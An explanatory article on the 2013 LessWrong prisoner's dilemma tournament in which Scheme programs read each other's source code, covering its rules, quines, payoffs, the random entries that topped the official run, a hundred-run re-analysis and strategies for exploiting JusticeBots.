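# The 2013 LessWrong prisoner's dilemma tournament with visible source code

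## The game, the rules and what the programs were given

In the 2013 LessWrong prisoner's dilemma tournament, computer programs played against each other, and each received its opponent's source code before choosing a move. LessWrong is an online forum, founded in 2009, where members discuss reasoning, decision theory and artificial intelligence. Alex Mennen, a member, wrote the rules and ran the programs. He received 21 entries, and the top three did not use their opponents' code and chose their moves at random.

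In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* labels the payoffs with four letters. Two cooperators get R each and two defectors get P each. If the moves differ, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, since T > R and P > S, but if both players reason this way, each gets P when they could have had R. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of moves where neither player can gain by changing only their own move. In the one-shot version, the players meet once, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

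Suppose now that each player submits a program, and each program reads the other before it moves. The opponent's move can no longer be treated as fixed, as it was in the case for defecting, because a program that reads yours can base its move on what yours would do.

Game theorists study this as program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs that can read one another. In the standard example, which a commenter posted soon after Mennen announced the contest, a program cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Such programs are called CliqueBots. If two players submit the same CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each player gets R. A player who switches to any other text meets a defector and gets P at best, so neither has a reason to switch. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium here, although it can't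 be one in the original game. A pair of programs that always defect is also an equilibrium. Cooperation can thus be stable, but the theory doesn't determine which program to send to a contest full of strangers.

The game needs a referee who guarantees that the code on display is the code that runs. In another forum discussion of such games, one critic objected that a real prisoner's dilemma has no trusted third party, and that without one the "source code" is worthless. The reply was that this is indeed a different game, but that real agents do know something about each other, and a model in which they know everything is a natural place to start.

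### From the 2011 tournament to the 2013 one

In the 1980s Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, ran two computer tournaments of the iterated game, in which the same two players meet many times. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates on the first turn and then copies the opponent's previous move. According to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), only a report survives from the first tournament, while the entries for the second survive but its tournament code does not.

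In August 2011 a LessWrong member who wrote as prase decided to repeat the exercise on the forum. Under the rules in *Prisoner's Dilemma as a Game Theory Laboratory*, strategies played matches of 100 turns. Each player got 4 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator 0. A strategy could see every earlier turn of the current match but not the opponent's source code. Twenty-five people sent in 21 distinct strategies, and a variant of Tit for Tat that always defected on the last two turns won. Two other strategies, one of them from a control group of prase's blog readers, experimented on their opponents to build a statistical model of them. Both did badly because, according to prase, they lost more points by experimenting than they gained from what they learned.

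Letting programs read each other's source code would remove that drawback. In the comments on the 2011 results, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, listed three variants he wanted to see. He said the really interesting one was a contest in which each program gets a copy of the other's code and may analyse it. He suggested a limit of 10,000 instructions a turn, with both players scoring zero if either ran out. Another member, darius, soon posted a rough working version. Two years later Mennen, who believed that nobody had yet held such a tournament, announced his own and returned to the one-shot game.

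### The rules

Each person or team sent Mennen a single function in Scheme, a small dialect of the programming language Lisp. The function took the opponent's source code as its only input and had to return the symbol C or D. There were 21 entries, and each program played one round against each of the other 20. The program with the highest total score won. A forum member, VincentYu, offered a prize of half a bitcoin, then worth about 50 dollars. Entries closed at noon Pacific time on 5 July 2013.

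Each program had 10 seconds to answer C or D. Anything else counted as "Other", including a crash, a timeout or the full word "Cooperate". Mennen's first automatic timer took about 18 seconds to stop an infinite loop, so he timed the runs himself, stopped overlong ones by hand and discarded any result that had taken more than 10 seconds.

Mennen allowed entrants to use random numbers, read the system clock and start threads, which are computations that run side by side. A program can use a thread to stop a simulation of its opponent that runs too long. Entrants could not import libraries. Mennen at first banned only opening files, but widened the ban to all input and output after commenters pointed out that a program might still fetch code over the network or run its computations on a faster machine elsewhere. One commenter suggested allowing only pure functions, which always return the same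 answer to the same input, and limiting computation steps instead of seconds. This would have made programs far easier to analyse, but would have excluded every program that chose at random.

Each person could contribute to only one entry and could not copy another entrant's code, but entrants could publicly describe how their programs behaved. A commenter quickly pointed out that without these restrictions, the contest would have depended on who could submit the most copies of a program that cooperates with its own copies.

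### Running an opponent and reproducing oneself

In Scheme the text of a program is a list, and lists are what Scheme programs handle best. An entry could search its opponent's list piece by piece. It could also apply eval, the function that turns source code into a running program. The sample entry that Mennen published with the rules did this, and it fits in three lines:

```
(lambda (x)
  (if (eq? ((eval x) '(lambda (y) 'C)) 'C)
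      'C 'D))
```

Here x stands for the opponent's code, and `(eval x)` turns it into a working program. The sample entry runs that program against an imaginary rival whose source code is `(lambda (y) 'C)`, a function that ignores its input and returns C. (The apostrophe marks what follows it as text to pass along rather than code to run.) If the opponent returns C against this rival, the sample entry returns C in the real round. Otherwise it returns D.

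It takes more work to find out how the opponent would treat the entry itself. For that the entry must pass its own text to `(eval x)`, and under Mennen's rules it received only the opponent's text and could not open the file that held its own. The way round this is a quine, a program that produces its own source code without reading it from anywhere. The usual construction has two halves, a template and a quoted copy of the template. This is a classic example in Scheme:

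```
((lambda (x) (list x (list 'quote x)))
 '(lambda (x) (list x (list 'quote x))))
```

A two-line program can reproduce its own source code. The first line is a function that takes a piece of text and returns it followed by a quoted copy. The second line is a quoted copy of that function. Applying the function to this copy returns the whole program. A tournament entry can use the same method to reconstruct its own source code and pass it to a simulated opponent.

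Several people found the quine requirement needlessly fiddly and suggested giving each program its own source as a second input. Mennen was willing until a commenter explained what would change, and in the end he kept the rule. A program can test whether opponent X cooperates only with exact copies of itself by making two disguised versions of X, with different text and the same behaviour, and running them against each other. If they defect, X probably recognises itself by comparing text. A quine cannot easily detect such a disguise, whereas a program that receives its own source could check it for tampering, for instance with a cryptographic signature. Another participant replied that the difference is smaller than it looks, because a program written for either format can be mechanically wrapped to work in the other, but he then noticed that his own wrapper left a detectable trace.

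Some readers complained about the choice of Scheme. One was reluctant to enter because he disliked Lisp syntax and did not want to learn a language just for the tournament. A second agreed and thought Java or Python would have drawn far more people. Others doubted that these extra people could have done much, since Python is much harder to parse than Scheme. One commenter thought that learning Scheme and writing an interpreter for it would take less work than understanding Python's internals.

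Both sides have a point, because Scheme suited the few entrants who meant to analyse code but was an obstacle for everyone else. Later comments suggest that it affected what some of them submitted. In *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the thread in which Mennen published the scores, one entrant says he simulated the whole competition in Python. He then submitted a program that always cooperates, partly because he found the more complex programs too difficult to write in Scheme in the time he had set aside. Another reader had planned an elaborate strategy but never entered because they lacked the time to learn the language. It is not known how many others stayed away for the same reason.

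### Payoffs

The table below gives a program's points, followed by its opponent's. The values are inferred from an entrant's remark and the published scores.

| | Opponent: C | Opponent: D | Opponent: Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Other** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Quinn, who wrote entry S (Mennen labelled the entries A to U), gave the lower payoffs in the *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* thread. Quinn said that mutual defection earned each program 1 point, and that a defector whose opponent timed out got 1 while the opponent got 0. A program that timed out was scored as if it had cooperated, so cooperating with a defector was worth 0.

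The two higher payoffs can be worked out from the scores, assuming they are whole numbers. Entries H (CooperateBot), I (Sean Nolan) and J (oaz) always cooperated, so all their points came from mutual cooperation. They scored 24, 28 and 26, and the only whole number above 1 that divides all three is 2, so mutual cooperation earned 2 points. Entry K (selbram) defected against everybody and scored 34. It would have scored 20 if every opponent had also defected, so the other 14 points came from opponents that cooperated, each adding the same amount to the basic 1 point. At least three opponents (H, I and J) cooperated, and the added amount must be more than 1 if exploiting a cooperator is to beat cooperating with it. The added amount is therefore 2, which means that seven opponents cooperated with K and that defecting against a cooperator earned 3 points.

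These numbers have a convenient property. A program gets 1 point for defecting, whatever the opponent does, and 2 points if the opponent cooperates, whatever it does itself. Over the whole tournament, then,

score = (own defections) + 2 × (opponents who cooperated).

Universal mutual defection would give everyone 20 points and universal mutual cooperation 40, and a program that defected against 20 cooperators would have 60. Cooperating in a given round takes 1 point off a program's score, and an opponent's cooperation adds 2, so cooperating raises the expected score only if it makes that opponent more likely to cooperate by a probability of more than one half. It doesn't change the probability for an opponent that ignores its input, but raises it from 0 to 1 for an opponent that cooperates exactly when it finds that the program does.

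### "Other", and the rival who runs out of time

The formula also covers "Other", since a program that failed to answer didn't get the point for defecting, and its opponent didn't get the points it would have received if the program had cooperated. Mennen designed it this way to rule out two tricks that programs might try when they can read each other's code, which were refusing to halt as a kind of threat and feeding the opponent something that makes it hang. Failing to answer always scored exactly 1 point less than defecting. A program that caused its opponent to fail got the same score as if the opponent had defected, so it gained nothing by doing so.

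Nobody gains points when a program tricks its opponent into timing out. A commenter objected that a time-out is still preferable against an opponent that is going to defect anyway, because the rival gets 0 points instead of 1, which helps the program's standing in the tournament. Mennen granted this but did not expect it to matter. With many entries, the effect on any one rival would be small, and an opponent that pays enough attention to the code to be tricked is probably looking for a way to cooperate, so tricking it would give up the better result of mutual cooperation. The commenter was unconvinced, arguing that the single points would add up if every clever program did this whenever mutual defection was otherwise certain.

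At least one entrant tried to make opponents time out. Quinn's entry S waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that ran it twice would exceed the time limit. Quinn reasoned that any opponent that tested S that thoroughly would defect against it anyway, and might as well lose a point. Entry T, by HonoreDB, timed out against S. After the contest, another participant suggested giving both players −1 whenever a program failed to halt, which would have penalized the program that caused the timeout too.

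### Playing for points or for first place

The dispute over time-outs is part of a wider one. A player in the prisoner's dilemma cares only about its own payoff, but an entrant who wants the prize of half a bitcoin cares about finishing ahead of everyone else, and these aims can conflict.

One commenter illustrated this with four programs. In the first case, A and B cooperate with each other and every other pair defects, so under the payoffs above A and B share first place with 4 points each. In the second, A also cooperates with C, and B, C and D all cooperate among themselves. A rises to 5 points but B and C have 6, so A loses the tournament despite doing better at the dilemma. Someone replied that most of the change comes from games A doesn't play in, and that the same thing happens in any round-robin chess tournament.

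The critic then produced a case in which only A's games change. At first A, B and some other programs all defect against one another and tie. Then A adopts a policy that secures mutual cooperation with all the others but lets B exploit it. With two others, A goes from 3 points to 4, and B from 3 to 5. The objection therefore holds under Mennen's own payoffs, but only in a tiny field. With three others, A and B tie, and with 19, as in the actual contest, A would finish on 38 and B on 22. Two programs that move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation each gain a point on all the remaining entrants and lose nothing to each other. Programs playing for rank in a field of 21 therefore still had plenty of reason to cooperate, which is roughly what Mennen had assumed about time-outs.

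After the scores were out, a participant in the *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* thread repeated the complaint that the tournament turned a game in which everyone can gain into a winner-take-all contest. The participant proposed rewarding entrants with something in unlimited supply, such as forum karma or funny cat pictures, in proportion to their performance. Another observed that the humans had been playing to win a different game from the nominal one.

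Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who later ran his own prisoner's dilemma tournament, discusses the problem of spite in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, using Mennen's contest as one of his examples. He thinks the principled solution would be to pay entrants in proportion to their points, but this rewards people merely for entering, and an entry fee to offset that might fall under gambling law. He instead proposes splitting the entrants into two groups. Each program would play only against the other group and be ranked only within its own, so it would never compete for rank with a program it plays. The results would be less informative because each program would face fewer opponents. With 21 entries, each would have faced 10 or 11 instead of 20.

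Oesterheld guesses that spite matters little in simple prisoner's dilemmas, because they give players few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much themselves. Mennen's time limit did provide one, though one point per victim is little evidence against Oesterheld's guess. The other distortion Oesterheld mentions seems more serious for this contest. When only the top places count, a strategy with a small chance of a very high score can be better than a reliable one with a higher average. Mennen offered a single prize, decided it on one round per pair, and let programs call a random number generator, so an entrant could make a program's score volatile with one line of code.

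## The result: three random programs on top, and a hundred repetitions

The official run, a single round-robin, decided the contest, and three random programs took the top places. Margaret Sy's entry Q won with 39 points, followed by rpglover64's entry A with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT's entry C with 36. Entries G (itaibn), K (selbram) and N (BloodyShrimp) tied for fourth with 34.

Each pair of programs met only once, so a few lucky choices could move a program several places. To average out this luck, a commenter in the *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* thread ran the same 21 programs against each other another 100 times. The runs took about a day, and the commenter posted the mean scores, the test code and its raw output. Entry S (Quinn), which had officially tied for seventh, came first with a mean of 37.08. K followed with 36.15, then Q with 34.95 and N with 34.37. C and A fell to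 sixth and seventh.

| Entry | Entrant (program) | Official score | Hundred-run mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 |
| A | rpglover64 | 38 | 32.03 |
| C | THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.48 |
| G | itaibn | 34 | 28.42 |
| K | selbram | 34 | 36.15 |
| N | BloodyShrimp | 34 | 34.37 |
| R | So8res (NateBot) | 33 | 32.93 |
| S | Quinn | 33 | 37.08 |
| O | caa | 32 | 31.06 |
| E | Devin Bayer | 30 | 28.75 |
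| I | Sean Nolan | 28 | 26.06 |
| B | Watson Ladd | 27 | 28.53 |
| F | Billy (Mimic--) | 27 | 29.62 |
| J | oaz | 26 | 26.10 |
| L | Alexei | 25 | 27.21 |
| M | LEmma | 25 | 25.14 |
| P | nshepperd | 25 | 26.55 |
| D | skepsci | 24 | 24.94 |
| H | CooperateBot | 24 | 26.12 |
| T | HonoreDB | 23 | 26.43 |
| U | SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | 20 | 24.24 |

Luck still affects the means, but not much. A program earns between 0 and 3 points a game, so its score over 20 games can't have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above 6.7 points. Averaging over 100 runs cuts the typical error to a tenth of that, or 0.67 at most. The actual errors look much smaller, since H (CooperateBot), I (Sean Nolan) and J (oaz), which cooperate with everyone, ended within 0.06 of each other. Even so, Q's lead of 0.58 over N may be chance. All 100 runs used the same 21 programs, so averaging them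 reduces the effect of luck in the games but not in who entered.

The official scores add up to 617. Each of the 21 programs played 20 games, so the average was about 1.47 points per program per game, and the repetition gives the same figure. Universal defection would have given an average of 1 and universal cooperation 2. Universal defection would have produced a total of 420, and each cooperative move adds one point to that, so programs cooperated in about 197 of their 420 moves. The true number is a little higher because each crash or timeout took a point off the total. The three CooperateBots made 60 of the cooperative moves.

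If all 21 entrants had submitted programs that chose between cooperating and defecting by flipping a fair coin, the average score would have been 1.5. The actual programs averaged no more than that, even though they had full access to their opponents' source code.

### What the random programs did

A program that flips a coin fits on one line. In Racket, the version of Scheme that Mennen used, `(random 2)` returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, so an entrant could have written:

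```
(lambda (x) (if (= (random 2) 0) 'C 'D))
```

The program never looks at x, its opponent's code.

According to a commenter who went through the entries, A and C both behaved like this, cooperating half of the time, while Q defected 80% of the time. As a rough check, if A and C were effectively the same program, their long-run averages should agree, and they do to within 0.45 points. The payoffs limit how much they should differ by chance. A coin-flipper's own move is worth 0 or 1 point, with a variance of 1/4, and the opponent's move is worth 0 or 2 points, with a variance of at most 1. Over 20 games the variance is therefore at most 25 and the standard deviation at most 5, so two averages of 100 runs could easily differ by half a point. The two-point gap between A and C in the official run was due to luck.

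Q's average is consistent with the 80% figure but can't establish it alone. It lies between the averages of the two fair coins and that of K, which defected against everyone in the official run.

The description of G is harder to confirm. BloodyShrimp counted it as a fourth random player whose author had obfuscated the code somewhat, and another commenter noticed that it contained a condition that always had the same result. Yet G averaged 28.42, about four points less than A and C. Chance can't plausibly account for a gap that large over 100 runs, so G was not simply a third copy of A. If G did choose at random, the likely explanations are that it cooperated more than half of the time, which would lower its score in this field, or that it flipped a fair coin but looked different enough from A and C that about two fewer opponents cooperated with it. The official run weakly favours the first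 explanation, because G cooperated with all three CooperateBots, which a fair coin would do one time in eight.

### How lucky the winner was

The same commenter reported that Q defected against every opponent except K in the official run. Q's 39 points therefore consist of 19 for its defections and 20 for ten opponents that cooperated. The odd total gives the report slight support, because it means Q must have defected an odd number of times.

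On average, a program that defects with probability 0.8 defects 16 times in 20 games. The probability that it does so at least 19 times is

20 × 0.8¹⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.07,

or about 7%. Q needed all 19. If its opponents had made the same moves and Q had defected 18 times, it would have had 38 points, which is level with A at best. With the usual 16 it would have had 36. Its opponents were also slightly more cooperative than usual, as its hundred-run mean implies about 9.5 cooperating opponents per run instead of ten. Of the four points by which Q beat its own average, then, three came from its own random numbers and one from its opponents' moves.

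A and C were also lucky, scoring 6.0 and 3.5 points above their averages. If each random program has an even chance of beating its average, all three will do so in about one run in eight. That isn't extraordinary luck, but the top of the table would have looked quite different without it.

The three CooperateBots also show how much chance affected the scores, because they behave identically. Their official scores imply that 12 opponents cooperated with H, 14 with I and 13 with J. These differences must come from opponents that chose at random. A, C and Q alone would give a CooperateBot's score a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and any other opponent with a random element would add to that. The four-point spread among the three CooperateBots is therefore about as large as expected, and it exceeds the three points between first and third place. The scores of programs that randomise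 vary even more, because their own moves change from run to run as well as their opponents'.

Quinn's S was unlucky in the official tournament. It cooperated only with the three CooperateBots, so it earned 17 points by defecting, and its official score of 33 implies that eight opponents cooperated with it. In the repetition, an average of ten cooperated. Two more cooperating opponents would have given S 37 points and third place.

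No program averaged even 38, let alone 39. Even the best program needed some luck to win a single run in this field.

### Why one simulation can't catch a coin

The sample entry in Mennen's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, runs its opponent once as a test and then makes the same move the opponent made. This works well against a program that always gives the same answer to the same input. It fails against a random program because the opponent draws a new random number in the real game, so its move there is independent of its move in the test.

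Suppose the opponent is a fair coin. It doesn't matter which imaginary rival the sample entry puts in front of it, since the coin ignores its input. Four things can happen, each with probability one quarter:

| Coin's move in the test | Coin's move in the game | Coin's score | Sample entry's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 2 | 2 |
| C | D | 3 | 0 |
| D | C | 0 | 3 |
| D | D | 1 | 1 |

A quarter of the time, the coin passes the test and then defects. selbram, who wrote K, said this was one reason the random programs did well, because a simulation may happen to show a random program cooperating at just the moments that make it seem worth cooperating with.

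But the coin is just as likely to fail the test and then cooperate with a program that defects. The coin and the sample entry both average 1.5 points. Against an opponent that tests once, that is better than the 1 point a program would get by always defecting, but worse than the 2 points it would get by always cooperating.

### What randomising is worth

The same reasoning applies to the whole field. Let p be the probability that a random program cooperates. Its expected score is 1 − p points per game from its own defections, plus two points for each opponent that cooperates. If an opponent runs the program once and then decides, let a be the probability that it cooperates after seeing D, and a + b the probability that it cooperates after seeing C. Its overall probability of cooperating is then a + bp. For the sample entry, a is 0 and b is 1. For an opponent that ignores its input, b is 0,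 and for one that cooperates only with defectors, b is −1.

Adding up all 20 opponents gives

expected score = 20 + 2 × (sum of a) + p × (2 × (sum of b) − 20).

This is a straight line in p. If the sum of b is greater than 10, the line rises and the program should always cooperate. If the sum is less than 10, the program should always defect. If it is exactly 10, p makes no difference. A mixture of cooperating and defecting never has a higher expected score than the better of the two pure strategies.

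The table below shows mean scores over the hundred runs. The last column is calculated from those scores, assuming that K defected against everyone in the repeated runs, as it had in the official run.

| Program | Probability of cooperating | Hundred-run mean | Opponents that cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, I and J | 1 | 26.1 | 13.0 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 32.3 | 11.1 |
| Q | 0.2 | 35.0 | 9.5 |
| K | 0 | 36.2 | 8.1 |

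The more a program defected, the higher it scored. Opponents did respond to cooperation: 13 of them cooperated with a CooperateBot and only eight with K. But cooperating with all 20 opponents loses 20 points, and five more cooperating opponents add only ten. The field behaved as if it contained five programs like the sample entry and fifteen that ignored whether their opponent cooperated. Cooperating with everyone would have raised a program's score only if more than ten opponents had responded to it.

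K is not quite a DefectBot (a program that always defects), because it contains code that may have led some opponents to treat it differently. Another commenter, hylleddin, looked at every program that cooperated with K in the official run. Apart from Q, which moved at random, only T (HonoreDB) would have defected against a one-line DefectBot. If that is the only difference, a real DefectBot would have averaged between 34.2 and 36.2, up to two points less than K, and might have finished slightly behind Q. So there is good evidence that Q's lean towards defection made it better than a fair coin, but we can't tell whether Q would have done better still by always defecting.

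Q might have gained a little from cooperating the remaining 20% of the time. The straight line holds only if each opponent tests once, and T tested more often. As HonoreDB described it, T ran its opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot and defected if the opponent cooperated both times, since such an opponent looked easy to exploit. Otherwise it simulated how the opponent would treat it and did the same. T therefore defects against a CooperateBot, which cooperates both times in the first test, and against a DefectBot, whose defection it copies. It cooperates with a random program only if that program defects at least once in the first test and cooperates in the second, which happens with probability p × (1 − p²). This is about 38% for a fair coin and 19% for Q. The coin's expected score against T is 1.25 points and Q's is about 1.18, compared with 1 for a DefectBot and 0 for a CooperateBot.

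So mixing can beat both pure strategies against an opponent that tests repeatedly and exploits consistent cooperation. The scores may show a small effect of this kind. A and C averaged about one point more than a straight line between the CooperateBots and K would predict, and Q about 0.8 more. Part of that may be noise, and it is small compared with the ten-point gap between K and the CooperateBots.

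### Whether random play won

One participant in the *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* thread inferred from the three random winners that no entrant had known how to make a program interpret another program's code. BloodyShrimp replied that it was "strictly true but a bit misleading" to say that nobody could do better than randomness in this tournament. The hundred repetitions suggest that even this reply conceded too much. S, K and N, which all ran or examined their opponents, beat A and C by about two points or more on average, and S and K also beat Q. K is an odd example of that approach succeeding, though, because selbram had built it to find partners for mutual cooperation and it ended up defecting against everyone.

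Q, C and A still did respectably in the repetition, finishing third, sixth and seventh out of 21 with almost no programming effort. Many of the more elaborate programs finished below them. But the comparison between Q and the two fair coins suggests that most of the points came from defection rather than unpredictability. Unpredictability offered a better chance of an unusually high score in a single run. A commenter named solipsist blamed the small number of trials for favouring such programs, and BloodyShrimp suspected that some entrants had chosen random play for this reason. Oesterheld's article for the Cooperative AI Foundation mentions a parallel in forecasting competitions, where forecasters rewarded for their rank have an incentive to misreport their predictions, often to make their scores more variable.

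Several people thought random programs would fail in a second contest. One predicted that they would be "utterly destroyed", since a program can easily check its opponent for randomness and defect if it finds any. Another participant said he would have written such a check if he had expected so many random entries. The commenter Zvi expected many programs to include such checks the next time, and a cleverer program to exploit those programs and win.

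A program can easily check for randomness by running its opponent ten times on the same input and seeing whether the answers differ. A fair coin gives ten identical answers only once in 512 attempts. Q would do so about 11% of the time, but nearly always by defecting, in which case a tester that defects has still made the right move. Searching the code for the word "random" would be quicker but less reliable, because K also called the random number generator, to produce an event with a probability of one in a hundred.

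To estimate how much such a check would change the scores, we can replace an opponent that copies a single simulated move, as the sample entry does, with one that recognises coins and defects against them. The coin's expected score in that game falls from 1.5 to 0.5, while the opponent's rises from 1.5 to 2. Three replacements like this would bring A and C down to about the field's average. Q's expected score against such an opponent would fall only from 1.2 to 0.8, because the sample entry rarely cooperated with it anyway.

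The program that does the checking gains only 1.2 points from it, half a point from each of A and C and 0.2 from Q. The commenter Kawoomba noted that always defecting against a fair coin beats it by four to one, which is correct under these payoffs (2 points to 0.5). Kawoomba added that an entrant could win without defecting against the coins, because results against a few random programs matter less than results against everyone else. The arithmetic supports this too, since S gained more on K by getting two extra opponents to cooperate than it could have by identifying every coin in the field.

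If many entrants had added the check, a second contest would therefore probably have gone badly for fair coins, but would only have been disappointing for a program like Q. A program could still have done well by defecting often, as long as few opponents made their cooperation depend on whether it defected. Another commenter wanted a tournament over several generations, in which programs would have to do well against other successful programs. That would have been a harder test for the random programs, because the opponents that cooperated with defectors would have dropped out early.

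Mennen was disappointed with the results and planned to hold another tournament only if he could find rules that made effective programs easier to write.

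## Programs that tested the opponent against a sample program

The easiest way to use an opponent's source code was to run it once against a sample program and copy the result. Mennen's example entry does this with the sample `(lambda (y) 'C)`, which is a CooperateBot. The entry is therefore what forum members called a JusticeBot, a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot. Mennen noted that there are endless ways to write a function that always returns C, and that the example entry tests the opponent against only one of them.

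JusticeBot needs no quine because it never tests how the opponent would treat JusticeBot. It gives the opponent CooperateBot's text as input, and that text is short enough to write into the program. Two JusticeBots also can't start an endless loop. The first runs the second against CooperateBot, the second runs CooperateBot, and CooperateBot returns C without running anything. Both JusticeBots then cooperate and get 2 points each.

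### Exploiting a JusticeBot

To exploit a JusticeBot, a program only has to cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against everyone else. If the entrant knows which CooperateBot the test uses, this takes one line:

```
(lambda (x) (if (equal? x '(lambda (y) 'C)) 'C 'D))
```

When the example entry runs this program against its sample, the two texts match and the program returns C, so the example entry cooperates. In the real round, the program receives the example entry's code, which doesn't match, so the program defects. It gets 3 points and the example entry gets 0.

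During the contest, a forum member called wubbles said they had submitted a program that cooperated only with programs that would cooperate with CooperateBot, and told the others to plan accordingly. wubbles admitted that someone could write a program that selectively defected against it, but thought this would be tricky without seeing the source code.

Exploiting a JusticeBot wasn't very tricky, because the exploiter doesn't need to know the text of the sample CooperateBot. One commenter proposed a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, a program from the theory of cooperation by proof. Every CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot, whatever its source code, so the exploiter cooperates with every CooperateBot and passes the test. A JusticeBot defects against PrudentBot because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBots, so the exploiter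 defects against the JusticeBot.

The same trick works without any proofs if DefectBot takes PrudentBot's place:

```
(lambda (x) ((eval x) '(lambda (y) 'D)))
```

This program copies whatever its opponent does to a DefectBot. That means cooperating with a CooperateBot and defecting against a JusticeBot.

Yudkowsky replied to wubbles with a different objection, apparently as a joke. He said common sense required defecting against CooperateBot to punish it for cooperating with DefectBot. Someone reminded him that he had once told people to tolerate tolerance. The joke does relate to a real problem with JusticeBots, which defect against any program that defects against a CooperateBot, even if that program has good reasons to.

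### What wubbles submitted

A later commenter in the same thread wrote "Well played" and said that wubbles had actually submitted a program that defects only if its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot.

If this is right, the announcement was a bluff. An entrant who believed the announcement had a reason to submit a program that cooperated with CooperateBot, and the real program would then defect against it. If the entrant's program also cooperated with the real program, wubbles got 3 points and the entrant got 0. But because a DefectBot defects against CooperateBot, the reversed program cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0.

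Two participants who discussed entry B (Watson Ladd) after the contest described a simple test involving CooperateBot, so B could be the reversed program, but their remarks fit the program that wubbles announced better. Quinn, who wrote entry S, mentioned cooperating with CooperateBots "in hopes of tricking bots like submission B", which makes sense only if B rewarded that. Sniffnoy, who had been designing a program that would defect against CooperateBots, thought that B would defect against it, whereas a reversed JusticeBot would have cooperated.

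The scores don't show which rule B followed. B averaged 28.53 points in the hundred-run repetition. Under the announced rule, it would have cooperated with about 13 opponents, and about 11 must have cooperated with it to produce that average. Under the reversed rule, it would have defected about 14 times, and only about seven opponents must have cooperated with it. Neither figure is implausible, since 13 opponents on average cooperated with a CooperateBot and eight with entry K (selbram), which always defected.

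Seven opponents cooperated with K in the official run. Comments in the *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* thread account for six of them: the three CooperateBots, Q (Margaret Sy), T (HonoreDB) and U (SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot). hylleddin found that all seven except Q and T would also have cooperated with a DefectBot, so the seventh could be a reversed JusticeBot. It could also be the program of another entrant, who had noticed that it cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, thought "This is not a good sign", and left it unchanged. If both descriptions are accurate, these are different programs, because a reversed JusticeBot cooperates with itself.

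B was probably an ordinary JusticeBot, then. Either wubbles wrote some other entry, or one of the commenters misread the code.

### Why three people entered a CooperateBot

Entries H (CooperateBot), I (Sean Nolan) and J (oaz) did nothing except cooperate. Two of their authors explained why.

One entrant read the forum discussion before the deadline and noticed that people wrote much more about enforcing mutual cooperation than about exploiting vulnerable programs. The entrant guessed that the other programs would cooperate with a CooperateBot but might fail to cooperate with each other. Another participant pointed out that people designing programs to exploit others had no reason to discuss them in public.

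The entrant later called the guess incorrect. It was mostly right about how the other programs would behave, but wrong about how much their cooperation would help a CooperateBot's score. On average, 13 of 20 opponents cooperated with a CooperateBot, compared with about 9.4 for the typical program. A CooperateBot gained about 7 points from the extra cooperation but gave up nearly 11 to get it, so it finished about 3 points below the average score.

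The other entrant, Illano, simulated the contest in Python using strategies from the comments. CooperateBot ranked fairly high because so many of those strategies checked whether their opponents cooperated with it. It lost mainly to random programs and DefectBots. Illano also thought that cleverer programs would have to avoid exploiting a CooperateBot if they wanted to trick the simpler ones, and he wanted a baseline for comparing the other entries.

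His argument about cleverer programs describes Quinn's S almost exactly. Quinn was nevertheless irritated that three CooperateBots had been entered, and complained that the people who submitted them had probably not been trying to win. Quinn at first called these people "trolls" but later changed the word to "players".

Several people disagreed. One asked whether submitting a DefectBot would also make someone a troll, and suggested that the organiser should have included one of each and announced it. Qiaochu_Yuan argued that people often play games without trying to win, so entrants should allow for that when guessing what the field will look like. A third said that in an experimental tournament, learning how strategies perform was more interesting than winning, and that even programs designed purely as obstacles were useful. wedrifid said more bluntly that anyone who cooperates with CooperateBot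 to trick others, and then guesses the field wrong, has only themselves to blame.

Quinn accepted responsibility for the wrong guess, which was a common mistake. So8res, who wrote entry R, had said before the deadline that he doubted anyone would be mad enough to submit a CooperateBot. But Zvi said afterwards that he would have expected at least one, though fewer than three.

### Entry S: cooperating with CooperateBots to win over the testers

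S cooperated with CooperateBots. Against every other opponent it waited nine seconds and then defected.

Cooperating with a CooperateBot earns one point less than defecting against it, and S couldn't avoid this loss by cooperating only when an opponent was testing it. A program given a CooperateBot's code receives the same input in a test as in a real round, so it has to make the same move in both unless it can detect that it is being simulated.

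In return, S won over the JusticeBots. A JusticeBot that would otherwise have defected cooperated, and S, which defected against it, got 3 points instead of 1. If the field contains c CooperateBots and t JusticeBots, the policy changes the score by

2t − c.

With three CooperateBots, S needed two JusticeBots to come out ahead. If there had been no CooperateBots, as Quinn seems to have expected, S would have lost no points by using the trick.

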